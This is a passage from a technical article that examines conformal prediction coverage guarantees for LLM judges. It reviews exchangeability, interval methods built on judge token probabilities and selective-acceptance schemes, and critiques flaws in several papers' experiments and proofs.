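A personal judgement of exchangeability may still support a guarantee to other people. Philip Dawid, a British statistician, agrees with de Finetti that there are no true probabilities in nature. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), an interview by Vovk and Shafer, he describes a statistical model as something that people with different opinions have in common. Two colleagues may disagree about how often the judge errs, but if both accept that the order of the answers is uninformative, the same 90% guarantee holds for both.

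Richard von Mises and Kolmogorov instead tied probability to frequency. In Kolmogorov's version, as Vovk reports it, an event has probability p under given conditions if, when those conditions are repeated many times, the fraction of trials in which the event occurs is practically certain to be close to p. The trials presumably have to be independent, which puts IID data at the center of the theory. For a frequentist, a claim of 90% coverage therefore has a clear meaning only if someone can say what would be repeated, including which users ask, which version of the chatbot answers, who rates the answers, and how the company picks the calibration set.

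The frequentist claim can also be wrong. Kolmogorov's second principle is that an event of very small probability will not happen in a single trial. One miss does not disprove a 90% guarantee, but 60 misses among the next 200 answers would be so improbable that the company should give up the assumption.

The oldest objection is that conditions don't repeat. Leibniz and Jakob Bernoulli argued about this in 1703 and 1704, in *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*. Bernoulli had proved that observed frequencies approach the true ratio, and wanted to use this to find out, for example, how much more likely a man of 20 is to outlive a man of 60 than the reverse. Leibniz replied that new diseases keep appearing, and that no number of recorded deaths limits what nature may do next. Bernoulli answered that if diseases multiply over time, people must make new observations, and that anyone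 who used figures from London or Paris to determine how long remote ancestors lived would be badly wrong.

Bernoulli's answer is sensible advice for the company, which should collect new human ratings when its chatbot or its users change. But it doesn't fully answer Leibniz's point, because the company may learn of the change only after the old threshold has failed. A 90% guarantee for future answers therefore needs to include the conditions under which it lapses.

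Dawid complains more broadly that, by his estimate, 97% of statistics and machine learning assumes "just a bag of exchangeable goodies", which he finds limiting and boring. He prefers to compare forecasts with outcomes one at a time, with almost no restriction on how the sequence arises. Vovk has long felt the same way, but he is impressed by how much the assumption has made possible, including the methods that later relaxed it. He remains unsure whether it is the best place to start.

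### Exchangeability by design and by supposition

The company can largely avoid this dispute by creating the exchangeability itself. Suppose the chatbot gave 10,000 answers last month. A computer picks 299 of them at random, and people rate those. If the new item is also picked at random from the remaining 9,701, the random selection makes all 300 items exchangeable, even if the chatbot changed in the middle of the month or some users asked the same question fifty times. On average over the random draw, at least 90% of the 9,701 prediction sets will contain the rating a person would have given.

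*Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) develops this idea for surveys. It assumes a fixed, finite population, a known method of sampling from it, and a test item picked uniformly at random from the same population. The guarantee then depends only on the sampling method. This approach is compatible with all the views above, because the employee has no reason to think the order is informative, the frequentist can repeat the draw, and Leibniz's new diseases can't be added to a month that is already over.

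The sample must also be random in practice. If the company rates the answers that users complained about, or the first 299 of the month, it has no such guarantee. Nor does it have one if it picks 330 at random and the raters skip 31 that look too technical, because the 299 ratings then represent only the answers that raters are willing to rate. The company may deliberately sample medication answers more heavily, but it must then use weights to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Wieczorek lists several papers on conformal prediction that appear to overlook this, treating data from a complex American medical survey as exchangeable despite the documented sampling design.

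Next month's answers, however, had no chance of being among the 299, so the company's random draw does not make them exchangeable with the calibration set. The company has to assume that they are. This may be quite reasonable for a stable product with stable users, and statistical tests can reveal some violations once people have rated a few of the new answers. But the coverage proof takes this empirical assumption as given.

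Papers on model judges generally acknowledge that they rely on exchangeability. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which applies split conformal prediction to rankings of language models, states it as an assumption and discusses it as a limitation. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* also requires it, but warns only that the bounds "may become less tight" if the topic or the prompts change. That warning is too mild, because the proof of the bound no longer holds after such a change and actual coverage can be far below the target. The paper also points to consistent results on four benchmarks as a sign that the method applies widely, provided the calibration data come from the target domain.

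### Why random re-splitting cannot test the assumption

Researchers usually check a conformal method by splitting a benchmark with human ratings at random into a calibration part and a test part, and counting how often the prediction sets contain the human rating. They repeat this with new random splits and average the results.

A check that randomly splits one benchmark into calibration and test parts makes exchangeability true by construction. The benchmark's nonconformity scores are a fixed list of numbers, and the split puts n of them in the calibration part. Any test item's score is equally likely to have any rank among those n scores and itself, so average coverage over all possible splits reaches the target by the same count as in the rank proof. This holds for any list of numbers. If someone replaced every human rating with a random digit, average coverage would still reach 90%, although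 the prediction sets would be very wide.

The average coverage that Gupta and Kumar found over 20 random splits is therefore expected from random shuffling, apart from small chance variations. More splits would reduce those variations but add no new summaries. The informative result is the width of the sets, because no theorem determines it in advance.

Random splits can expose programming mistakes, such as counting the threshold from the largest gap instead of the smallest, but they can't show what happens when new answers differ from old ones. A threshold computed from the company's billing answers alone would cover too few of its medication answers. A random split of all 299 answers would not reveal this, because about a fifth of the answers in each part would be about medication.

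*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a widely used benchmark for summaries, has a similar limit. It contains human ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection. If a researcher puts a random 800 in the calibration half, a summary in the test half has, on average, between seven and eight other summaries of the same article in the calibration half, and about 50 by the same system. The chance that a given test summary has no other summary of its article in the calibration half is about one in 35,000.

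Every test summary therefore pairs an article and a system that both appear in the calibration half, though not together. Coverage on such a split is good evidence about other pairings from the same grid. But anyone who uses a judge today wants to know about coverage on articles outside the 100 and systems outside the 16, none of which could have been in the calibration half.

The difference in systems is probably large. The summarization systems that Fabbri and colleagues collected come from papers published between 2017 and 2019. One summary contains the words "camera camera camera", and experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency. Current language models rarely make such mistakes, so a judge may make different kinds of errors on their summaries. Fabbri and colleagues had the same worry about earlier data sets. They cite Maxime Peyrard's finding that automatic metrics agreed with each other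 on the weaker summaries in those data sets but diverged widely on the better summaries from newer systems.

A researcher can make the test harder by keeping whole articles or whole systems together when splitting, though this leaves only 100 articles or 16 systems to shuffle. The researcher could also calibrate on the older systems and test on the newer ones. No theorem guarantees 90% coverage on that split, so reaching it would be evidence that the threshold still works when systems change as much as they did between 2017 and 2019.

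## Prediction intervals around a judge's scores

When researchers split a benchmark at random, a correct conformal method reaches its target coverage on average, whatever the data. An average well below the target therefore suggests a mistake in the procedure, and published experiments with model judges report many such averages. Unlike the company's simple counting, these experiments use more of the judge's output than its rating.

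### From token probabilities to an interval

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible token before it picks one. A judge that writes "4" may have given 4 a probability of 55% and 5 a probability of 40%, or it may have given 4 nearly 100%. The rating alone hides this difference. Sheng and colleagues make use of it in six steps:

1. The prompt names a criterion and asks the judge to reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 5.
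2. A program finds the rating in the reply and reads off the log probabilities of all five ratings, combining tokens that mean the same, such as "2" and "two".
3. A statistical model turns these five numbers into a forecast of the human rating.
4. For each calibration item, a nonconformity score measures how badly the human rating fits the forecast.
5. The usual rank rule picks the threshold from these scores.
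6. The interval for a new item contains every rating whose score is within the threshold, and the program rounds its ends to ratings that people can actually give.

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) is one way to carry out steps 3 to 5. Its model forecasts a low and a high value that should usually enclose the human rating y, and the score is

s = max(low − y, y − high)

Suppose the forecast for a calibration answer is 3.2 to 4.4. A human rating of 4.67 lies 0.27 above the range, so the score is 0.27. A human rating of 4 lies inside the range, 0.4 from the nearer end, so the score is −0.4. If the threshold is 0.15, the method widens every forecast by 0.15 at both ends, and a new answer with the same forecast gets the interval 3.05 to 4.55. A negative threshold would narrow the forecasts.

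Guha, Natarajan and colleagues (2024) introduced R2CCP in *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification*. The method divides the scale into narrow bins and uses a neural network to estimate a probability for each. This gives a curve over the scale, and the method keeps the ratings where the curve is high enough. These ratings can form separate intervals, such as 1 to 1.35 and 2.02 to 3.1. Sheng and colleagues merge these into one interval from 1 to 3.1, which can't lower coverage because it only adds ratings.

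The judge's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this method to work. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied the same steps to vision-language models that rated answers to questions about images. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put more than 99% of its probability on a single rating in 83% of cases, but its rating matched the human one only 32% of the time. It still had the narrowest intervals of the three judges in the study. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to information in the tiny probabilities of the other four ratings, such as whether the second choice was a neighboring rating or a distant one.

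### Nine methods and three judges

Sheng and colleagues compared nine conformal methods, using GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judges. All three models are now several generations old, so intervals may well be narrower with current judges. They tested the methods on SummEval, DialSumm (1,400 dialogue summaries) and ROSCOE (four collections of about 200 machine-written chains of reasoning each). Each summary's label was the average of three human ratings, so these labels came in steps of a third, while ROSCOE's were whole numbers. They aimed for 90% coverage, split each data set in half at random 30 times, and averaged the results.

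The table gives coverage before rounding for five of the methods, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The number in brackets is the average interval width (upper end minus lower end), which can range from 0 to 4. DROP and GSM8K are the parts of ROSCOE on reading comprehension and school mathematics, respectively.

| Method | SummEval, consistency | SummEval, coherence | ROSCOE, DROP | ROSCOE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
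| CQR | 94.2% (1.15) | 93.2% (2.87) | 96.7% (3.82) | 95.7% (3.53) |
| LVD | 92.4% (1.01) | 89.8% (2.73) | 83.1% (2.49) | 89.6% (3.08) |
| R2CCP | 90.9% (0.69) | 89.6% (2.62) | 84.7% (2.43) | 85.1% (2.15) |
| Boosted CQR | 87.8% (1.01) | 87.8% (2.73) | 78.6% (2.63) | 82.5% (3.08) |
| CHR | 89.0% (0.67) | 83.0% (2.41) | 68.9% (1.86) | 78.7% (1.98) |

On SummEval, R2CCP's coverage was between 89.4% and 90.9% for every judge and criterion. On ROSCOE, its coverage was only 84% to 88%, and that of CHR, which builds its intervals from a histogram of likely ratings, was 69% to 82%. With a different evaluation prompt, CHR's coverage fell as low as 56%. In a side test on SummEval, GPT-4o did not produce narrower intervals than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and five rewordings of the prompt made little difference.

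Sheng and colleagues suggest that ROSCOE's small size led to poor calibration. In support, they show that R2CCP's average coverage rises toward 90% as the calibration set grows.

### Why coverage fell short

Small samples alone can't explain the shortfall, because a correct method's coverage averages at least 90% no matter how few calibration items it uses. With 100 items, coverage varies a good deal from split to split, but the average over 30 splits should nearly always be within about two points of 90%.

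The other results also count against this explanation. CQR covered 95% to 97% on the same ROSCOE data. CHR fell to about 80% for relevance and coherence on SummEval with the Qwen judge, even though the calibration half held 800 summaries. Kumar and colleagues had about 2,860 items in the calibration half, but CHR still averaged only 88.0% over ten splits, and a boosted method averaged 86.3%.

One mistake that would lower the average is leaving out the "+ 1" in the rank rule:

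| Calibration items | Coverage with the "+ 1" | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 800 | 90.0% | 89.9% |

Sheng and colleagues state the correct rule in their main text, but their appendix formulas for CQR and LVD omit the correction. With 100 calibration items, this would lower coverage by only one percentage point. But R2CCP may have had far fewer calibration items. By default, its software library, *R2CCP* by EtashGuha, sets aside only a fifth of the data it receives for calibration and fits the network on the rest. Sheng and colleagues report using the default settings except for training length, so the roughly 100 ROSCOE items in each calibration half would have left about 20 for calibration.

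If the correction was also missing from the software, R2CCP's expected coverage on ROSCOE would be 18/21, or 85.7%. Its twelve coverage figures there average 85.8% with one evaluation prompt and 87.0% with the other. This explanation is an inference from published settings, and the agreement could be a coincidence. But it would also explain why coverage rises toward 90% with larger calibration sets, since the omission lowers coverage less as the set grows. Sheng and colleagues would then be partly right, because small samples do reduce coverage when the correction is missing.

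The missing "+ 1" can't explain CHR's results, which fall 10 points short even with 800 items. A likelier cause is that the same items were used to fit the model and to calibrate it. Sheng and colleagues describe a calibration half and a test half but no separate part for fitting the model, although some of the software may have divided the calibration half internally. Kumar and colleagues say they trained their predictor on the calibration set. A flexible model partly memorizes the items it was fitted to, so a threshold computed from those same items comes out too low. CHR's neural network made 1,000 passes over the data with only five input numbers per item, so it could easily have memorized items.

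The worst result came from OrdinalAPS, which starts from the judge's most probable rating and adds neighboring ratings until their total probability reaches a threshold. With GPT-4o mini on SummEval, its intervals contained the human fluency rating only 13.65% of the time. The judge's fluency ratings differed from the human ones by about two points on average, but correct calibration would have widened the intervals to compensate, to the whole scale if necessary. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, a method of the same name had 99.9% coverage, with an average width of 3.99 out of 4. Users therefore can't tell from a conformal method's name alone whether the guarantee applies to a particular implementation.

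### Rounding to ratings that people can give

An interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one whole-number rating, 3. Rounding inward to 3 removes no ratings, so coverage stays the same. Rounding outward to the interval from 2 to 4 adds two ratings, so coverage cannot fall. Sheng and colleagues prove that rounding in either direction keeps at least 90% coverage if the original interval has it. If the original interval covers only 70%, rounding outward guarantees only 70%.

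In their experiments, each end of an interval moved inward or outward to the nearest possible rating. For R2CCP on relevance, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, coverage rose from 89.7% to 93.4% while the average width stayed at 1.97. The intervals still became less precise because they contained more ratings: an end that moves outward gains a rating, while one that moves inward loses none. When only certain ratings are possible, the number of ratings in an interval is a better measure of precision than its width.

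In Kumar and colleagues' data, the human ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 5. For the judge LLaVA-Critic, rounding the ends of R2CCP's intervals to whole numbers raised coverage from 90.0% to 98.1%, but it also raised the average width from 3.05 to 3.60. (The paper's printed formula rounds inward, which could not have raised either figure.) After rounding, 68.8% of the intervals spanned more than three quarters of the scale, which means they ran from 1 to 5 and excluded no possible rating.

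A company with a valid method and a 90% target should therefore round inward. Outward rounding can also hide a faulty method. On ROSCOE, it raised coverage above 90% for most methods, which Sheng and colleagues count as an advantage. CHR's coverage was still only 79% to 87%.

### Combining several judges

Liu combines the intervals of several judges in two steps. The first averages their lower ends and their upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have agreed more with the others in the past. The averaged interval has no guarantee of its own. If one judge's interval is 1 to 3 and another's is 4 to 5, equal weights give 2.5 to 4, which leaves out most of the ratings in the two original intervals.

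The second step restores the guarantee by treating the averaged interval as a forecast, computing the same score as CQR on a separate set of labelled items, and moving both ends by the resulting threshold. Liu's proof of 90% coverage is correct if the weights are fixed in advance, the separate items are used for nothing else, and the threshold follows the rank rule with the "+ 1". The proof uses this rule, but the description of the method gives the plain 90% quantile. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the judges' own intervals, because the second step corrects intervals that are too narrow or too wide.

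The reported results don't fit this theorem. With CHR on ROSCOE, the combined intervals covered only 71% to 79%. The separate set contained about 20 items, so the correct rule should give average coverage of 90.5%, and even the plain quantile should give 85.7%. With CQR, the combined coverage was about 96%, although the last step should have narrowed those intervals.

The combined figures are close to the averages of the single-judge figures. For CHR on CosmosQA, another part of ROSCOE, the three judges' figures of 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% average 74.1%, and the combined figure is 74.0%. The single-judge figures also match those of Sheng and colleagues to the second decimal, even though Liu calibrated each judge on 40% of the data and Sheng and colleagues used 50%. The theorem supports the method, but these numbers are not evidence of how it performs.

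It is also unclear whether adding judges narrows the intervals. Kumar and colleagues tried a different combination, feeding the token probabilities of all three judges into one model. The average width was 3.14, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone. They attribute the wider intervals to noise from the weaker judges.

### What the width measures

Two of the studies used GPT-4o mini to rate SummEval summaries and got opposite results about which criteria it judges well. Gupta and Kumar counted the ratings in each prediction set, from 1 to 5, while Sheng and colleagues measured the width of the interval. Gupta and Kumar also used 240 of the summaries and a different prompt, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

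| Criterion | Average gap between judge and human (Sheng and colleagues) | Average number of ratings in the set (Gupta and Kumar) | Average width with R2CCP (Sheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.79 | 3.17 | 1.97 |
| Coherence | 1.06 | 4.51 | 2.62 |
| Consistency | 1.07 | 4.76 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | 1.98 | 4.99 | 0.92 |

Gupta and Kumar's other three judges also had their smallest sets for relevance and their largest for fluency and consistency. They conclude that a criterion's difficulty is a fundamental property of the task, and that fluency and consistency scores deserve skepticism whichever judge gives them. But the comparison with Sheng and colleagues suggests that much of the difference comes from the scoring rule. Gupta and Kumar center each set on the judge's rating, so if the judge is consistently two points too harsh, the set has to be very wide to reach the human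 rating. A fitted model first learns to correct the harshness. For fluency, Sheng and colleagues found that the midpoint of the R2CCP interval had a mean squared error of 0.44, compared with 3.91 for the judge's rating.

Nearly all SummEval summaries are fluent, so the human ratings bunch near the top of the scale, and a short interval there would contain most of them without any judge. The narrow fluency intervals therefore don't show that GPT-4o mini is a good judge of fluency. The rank correlation between the interval midpoints and the human fluency ratings was 0.33, hardly better than the 0.32 for a probability-weighted average of the judge's ratings. The fitted model corrected the overall level of the judge's ratings but barely improved how well they ranked the summaries. To find out what a judge adds, a company could compute intervals from the human calibration ratings alone and see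 how much narrower they become when it includes the judge's ratings.

### Width as a sign of reliability for one item

Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of the prediction set to decide which individual ratings to trust. Across 1,918 ratings from all judges and criteria, the correlation between set size and the judge's error was 0.576. But most of this correlation reflects differences between criteria, since errors and sets are both large for fluency and smaller for relevance. Within single criteria, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance.

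Their method uses one threshold for all the items that a judge rates on a criterion, so it has little room to do better. With a threshold of 1, a rating of 3 always gives the set 2 to 4, and a rating of 5 always gives 4 to 5, which is smaller only because the scale ends at 5. Set size therefore depends only on the judge's rating, and the company would learn nothing new from it.

This can still produce a correlation between set size and error. If people rate nearly every summary 5 for consistency, a judge's 5 is usually right and has a small set, while a judge's 3 is usually wrong and has a larger one. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to give large sets to the same summaries, which they take as a sign that those summaries are hard to judge. It may show only that the judges give similar ratings. Gupta and Kumar recommend trusting a rating when its set contains at most two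 values. With a threshold of 1, that means trusting only 1s and 5s, which would be a poor policy if the judge gives 5s too freely.

Methods that use token probabilities can give intervals of different widths to two items with the same rating. Using standard tests, Sheng and colleagues found that the size of the errors varied with these probabilities for every judge and criterion on SummEval and DialSumm, but only for some collections and judges on ROSCOE. An interval's width can therefore be informative about a single summary, though less reliably about a chain of reasoning. The intervals can also vary less between runs than the ratings do. In one example, the judge rated the same summary 5 in one run and 4 in another, but the intervals were 4.61 to 5 and 4.63 to 5.

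Repeating the question is another way to get a signal for each item. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts each yes/no criterion to a judge in six wordings and uses a conformal p-value to give less weight to criteria on which the judge's answers conflict. If the calibration and test items are exchangeable, the probability that a verdict is correct but gets a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This limits how often the method discounts correct verdicts, but it doesn't ensure that incorrect ones get low weights.

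None of these signals has its own coverage guarantee, so a company that wants to act only on narrow intervals has to check their coverage separately or use one of the methods for selected items.

### When a valid interval is too wide

Kumar and colleagues' main data set contains 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of visual task, each rated by one person. With LLaVA-Critic as the judge, the average R2CCP width ranged from 2.08 for image aesthetics to 3.50 for questions about infographics. Questions about charts had the highest correlation between judge and human ratings, 0.507, but their intervals were still 3.08 wide. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can rank answers correctly without scoring them reliably, and they recommend pairwise comparison where intervals are wide.

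A correlation of 0.507 is too low to support much of this. In a straight-line forecast, a correlation of ρ reduces the typical error to √(1 − ρ²) of its size without the judge, so a correlation of 0.507 reduces it by only 14%. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the judge would put two randomly chosen answers in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge that ranked well but used the scale oddly would not have wide intervals here, because R2CCP learns from the human ratings how to convert the judge's scores. Wide intervals after that correction point to real disagreement between judge and rater, which would also affect pairwise comparisons. Pairwise comparison might still work better, but these results don't show it.

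The same judge and method gave an average interval width of 0.68 on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions, where the correlation was 0.906. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the clearer task and to labels that average several people's ratings. Both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The judge also matters, since Phi-4, a larger model, reached a correlation of only 0.128 on the same captions.

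Even one person's rating doesn't exactly determine the average of several people's ratings. Sheng and colleagues picked one of the three human ratings at random and used it to build an interval for the average of all three. For coherence on SummEval, this interval was 2.0 wide and covered the average 95.6% of the time, while R2CCP with GPT-4o mini gave intervals that were 2.65 wide with 89.9% coverage. For consistency, the human-based and model-based intervals were about equally wide, and on DialSumm the model-based ones were narrower on all four criteria. The comparison is rough, partly because the person's own rating counts toward the average, but it gives a sense of how narrow an interval anyone could expect.

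How narrow an interval needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose the company sends an answer to a human reviewer unless its whole interval is at 3 or above. An answer with an interval of 3 to 5 needs no review, but one with an interval of 2 to 5 does. If most intervals run from 1 to 5, as they did for LLaVA-Critic after rounding, most answers go to a reviewer and the judge saves little work, even though the coverage guarantee holds.

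The company wants to catch bad answers, so it also needs to know whether the intervals are right for them. For answers that people rated 1, LLaVA-Critic's scores were too high by 1.73 points on average, and coverage was 88.9%, slightly below the 90% target. A separate threshold for each human rating would restore 90% coverage.

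## Accepting only the verdicts a judge is confident about

Suppose the company now shows its judge two answers to the same question and asks which one people would prefer. With only two possible labels, a prediction set that contains both is uninformative. The company wants to keep the judge's verdict only when the judge is confident, and to know how often the verdicts it keeps are wrong. A 90% coverage guarantee doesn't give that error rate, because most of the errors may fall among the verdicts the company keeps.

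### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies a guarantee of this kind to model judges. The user chooses two numbers, α and δ. The first is now the tolerated error rate among accepted verdicts, where an error is a verdict that differs from the preference of most human raters. The second is the tolerated chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to an error rate above α.

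Suppose the company has human preferences for 500 pairs of answers and sets both numbers to 0.10. It tries four confidence thresholds (the figures are invented):

| Minimum confidence | Accepted pairs | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 280 | 20 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.80 | 340 | 32 | 9.4% | 11.8% |

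The last column is an exact binomial bound, the highest true error rate at which the sample would contain so few errors with probability δ. If the true rate at 0.90 were 8.8%, 200 accepted pairs would contain 12 or fewer errors 10% of the time. The company starts with the strictest threshold and moves down the list until a bound exceeds 10%. It therefore settles on 0.85 and accepts 56% of the pairs. If it had looked only at the observed error rates, it would have chosen 0.80.

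The first threshold can pass only if it accepts at least 22 pairs, because with fewer, the bound stays above 10% even if there are no errors.

The fixed order matters because each bad threshold has up to a 10% chance of passing its test by luck. If the company tested many thresholds and took the loosest one that passed, the chance of at least one bad threshold passing could be higher than 10%. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds would prevent this, but it would make every test stricter. Fixed-sequence testing controls the risk without that division. The company can end up with a bad threshold only if the first one on the list with a true error rate above 10% passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

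Jung and colleagues skip this argument in their proof and apply the bound for a single fixed threshold directly to the threshold picked from the data. Their theorem is still correct for any list of thresholds that the user fixes in advance.

The binomial bound needs IID data. Exchangeability is not enough if the company draws its calibration items from a small pool and only a few verdicts remain, and the same is true for the coverage that a single calibration set delivers. If many verdicts remain, the difference is negligible.

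### Confidence, cascades and results

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leads to few accepted verdicts. The most obvious measure, the probability that the judge assigns to its own verdict, tends to be too high. For GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, Jung and colleagues found an average gap of 0.196 between this probability and the actual rate of agreement with people. They reduced the gap to 0.039 with a method they call simulated annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human rater, and average the resulting probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated raters disagree.

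They also arranged judges in a cascade to save money. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judges every pair first. Pairs on which it isn't confident enough go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those still undecided go to GPT-4-turbo, which may also withhold its verdict. Each judge has its own threshold and a third of δ, so the chance that any of the three breaks the limit should be at most δ. This part of the proof has a small gap because it treats the earlier thresholds as fixed, although the same calibration items determined them. Using separate calibration items for each judge would close it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* keeps α and δ but uses a different second step, in which an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and withholds its verdict only if it remains uncertain.

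On TL;DR, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with δ = 0.10, used 500 calibration items, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. The cascade accepted 55.7% of the pairs on average, and agreement on the test items reached 90% in 90.8% of the runs. GPT-4-turbo alone, with the loosest threshold whose observed error rate was below 10%, accepted 57.7% but reached the target in only 47.5% of the runs. This is roughly as expected, because when a threshold is chosen to put the observed error rate right at the limit, the error rate on test items will exceed that limit about half the time.

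The accepted pairs were easier for people too. Jung and colleagues had three to five people rate each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' preferences between chatbot answers. On average, 90% of the raters sided with the majority on accepted pairs, compared with 82% on withheld ones. This suggests that the judge withholds verdicts for good reasons. But a company that compares two chatbots on the accepted pairs alone learns mainly about the clear-cut cases, and the chatbot that does better on those may not be better overall.

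### When higher confidence doesn't mean fewer errors

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that the guarantee assumes a judge's agreement with people rises with its confidence, which they show is often false. They reran the cascade with newer judges, such as Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for 85% agreement with δ still at 0.10. With simulated annotators, only two of eight combinations of cascade and data set reached the target in at least 90% of runs. The lowest share of runs was 37%, on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A confidence measure they trained for the purpose raised the share for all eight combinations, but again only two reached 90%.

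These results are a reason for caution, but the objection is mistaken. The argument for fixed-sequence testing doesn't depend on how errors vary with confidence. If the error rate rises and falls along the list, the test may stop at an early rise and miss a looser threshold that would have been safe. The company then accepts fewer verdicts than it could, but its limit still holds.

Something else must therefore explain the low success rates. Noise may explain some of them, because a run counts as a failure if agreement on a finite test set falls slightly short, even when the true rate meets the target. But noise can't explain the worst cases. When Jin and colleagues used the judge's plain probability on HH-RLHF, the two cascades accepted 59% and 72% of the pairs and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. A correct test on random splits would make such failures rare. A likely cause is a departure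 from the procedure, such as a fallback threshold for when no threshold passes.

Confidence can also be a poor guide when the judge has to pick the best of several responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* first narrows the candidates to a conformal shortlist, which restores the link between confidence and agreement, and then accepts or withholds a single choice from the shortlist. In the experiments, this approach had a higher acceptance rate than one-step methods.

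### SCOPE: a running account of errors

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, wanted to withhold fewer verdicts than the binomial bound requires. They start with a different measure of confidence, since many judges favor whichever answer comes first. SCOPE shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities that answer A is better. If these are 0.95 and 0.85, the average is p = 0.90. If the judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, the probabilities for A are 0.95 and 0.05, and the average is 0.50. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average:

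s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

It is 0.33 in the first case and 0.69, the maximum, in the second. SCOPE accepts a verdict if its score is at or below a threshold.

To set the threshold, SCOPE keeps an account of the calibration pairs that each candidate threshold would accept. A wrong verdict adds 1 − α, a correct one subtracts α, and the total must be at most −1. SCOPE takes the loosest threshold that meets this condition. With α = 0.10 and 100 accepted pairs:

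- 9 errors give 9 × 0.9 − 91 × 0.1 = −1, which passes.
- 10 errors give 10 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.1 = 0, which fails.

SCOPE's rule requires the number of errors plus one, divided by the number of accepted pairs, to be at most α. This is much weaker than the binomial bound, which at δ = 0.10 would permit only 5 errors in 100. In the company's example, SCOPE's rule would also allow the threshold of 0.80, since 33/340 is 9.7%.

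Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half for calibration and averaging over 1,000 random splits. At α = 0.10, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 0.097 and 0.099 for all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. The acceptance rates varied far more:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.246 | 0.594 | 0.430 |
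| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.504 | 0.892 | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.502 | 0.983 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.543 | 0.935 | 0.583 |

The 0.983 is less impressive than it looks. With both orders averaged, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only 10.6% of all RewardBench pairs, so there were few wrong verdicts to withhold.

SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as an uncorrected threshold. The increase must come from the entropy score, because the uncorrected threshold used the judge's plain probability. If both had used the same score, requiring a total of −1 instead of 0 could only have reduced the number of accepted verdicts.

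An average error rate just under 10% also differs from the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. If the error rates of individual calibration sets scatter evenly around 9.8%, nearly half of them are above 10%. A company that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months is better served by a limit that holds for 90% of calibration sets, even if that means accepting fewer verdicts.

### Why the proof of SCOPE fails

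Badshah and colleagues state that if the data are exchangeable, the probability that an accepted verdict is wrong is at most α. The rule resembles conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed to limit the average of a loss other than a simple miss. The loss might be the share of harmful passages in an answer that a judge fails to flag. The method picks the least strict setting for which

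(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the calibration items, and B is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new item's unknown loss. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The proof compares the chosen setting with the one that the method would choose if it also knew the new item's loss:

1. The second setting treats all n + 1 items alike, so by exchangeability the new item's average loss there is at most α.
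2. Because B is the worst case, the chosen setting is at least as strict as the second one.
3. A stricter setting never increases the loss, so the new item's average loss at the chosen setting is also at most α.

The third step fails for SCOPE's loss. When a stricter threshold withholds a correct verdict, the loss rises from −α to 0, so the total can both rise and fall as the threshold loosens. Suppose α is 0.10 and the ten most confident verdicts are correct, the eleventh is wrong, and the next nine are correct. The total is −1 after ten verdicts, −0.1 after eleven, and −1 again after twenty.

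Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can pass, fail and pass again, but their appendix doesn't solve the problem. There they assert that the new item's expected loss equals the expected average loss of all n + 1 items at the chosen threshold. That would be true if all n + 1 items had determined the threshold, but only the n calibration items did. If the assertion held, a threshold would on average do exactly as well on new items as on the items used to pick it. They took the rule from *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to question answering and makes the same step in its appendix.

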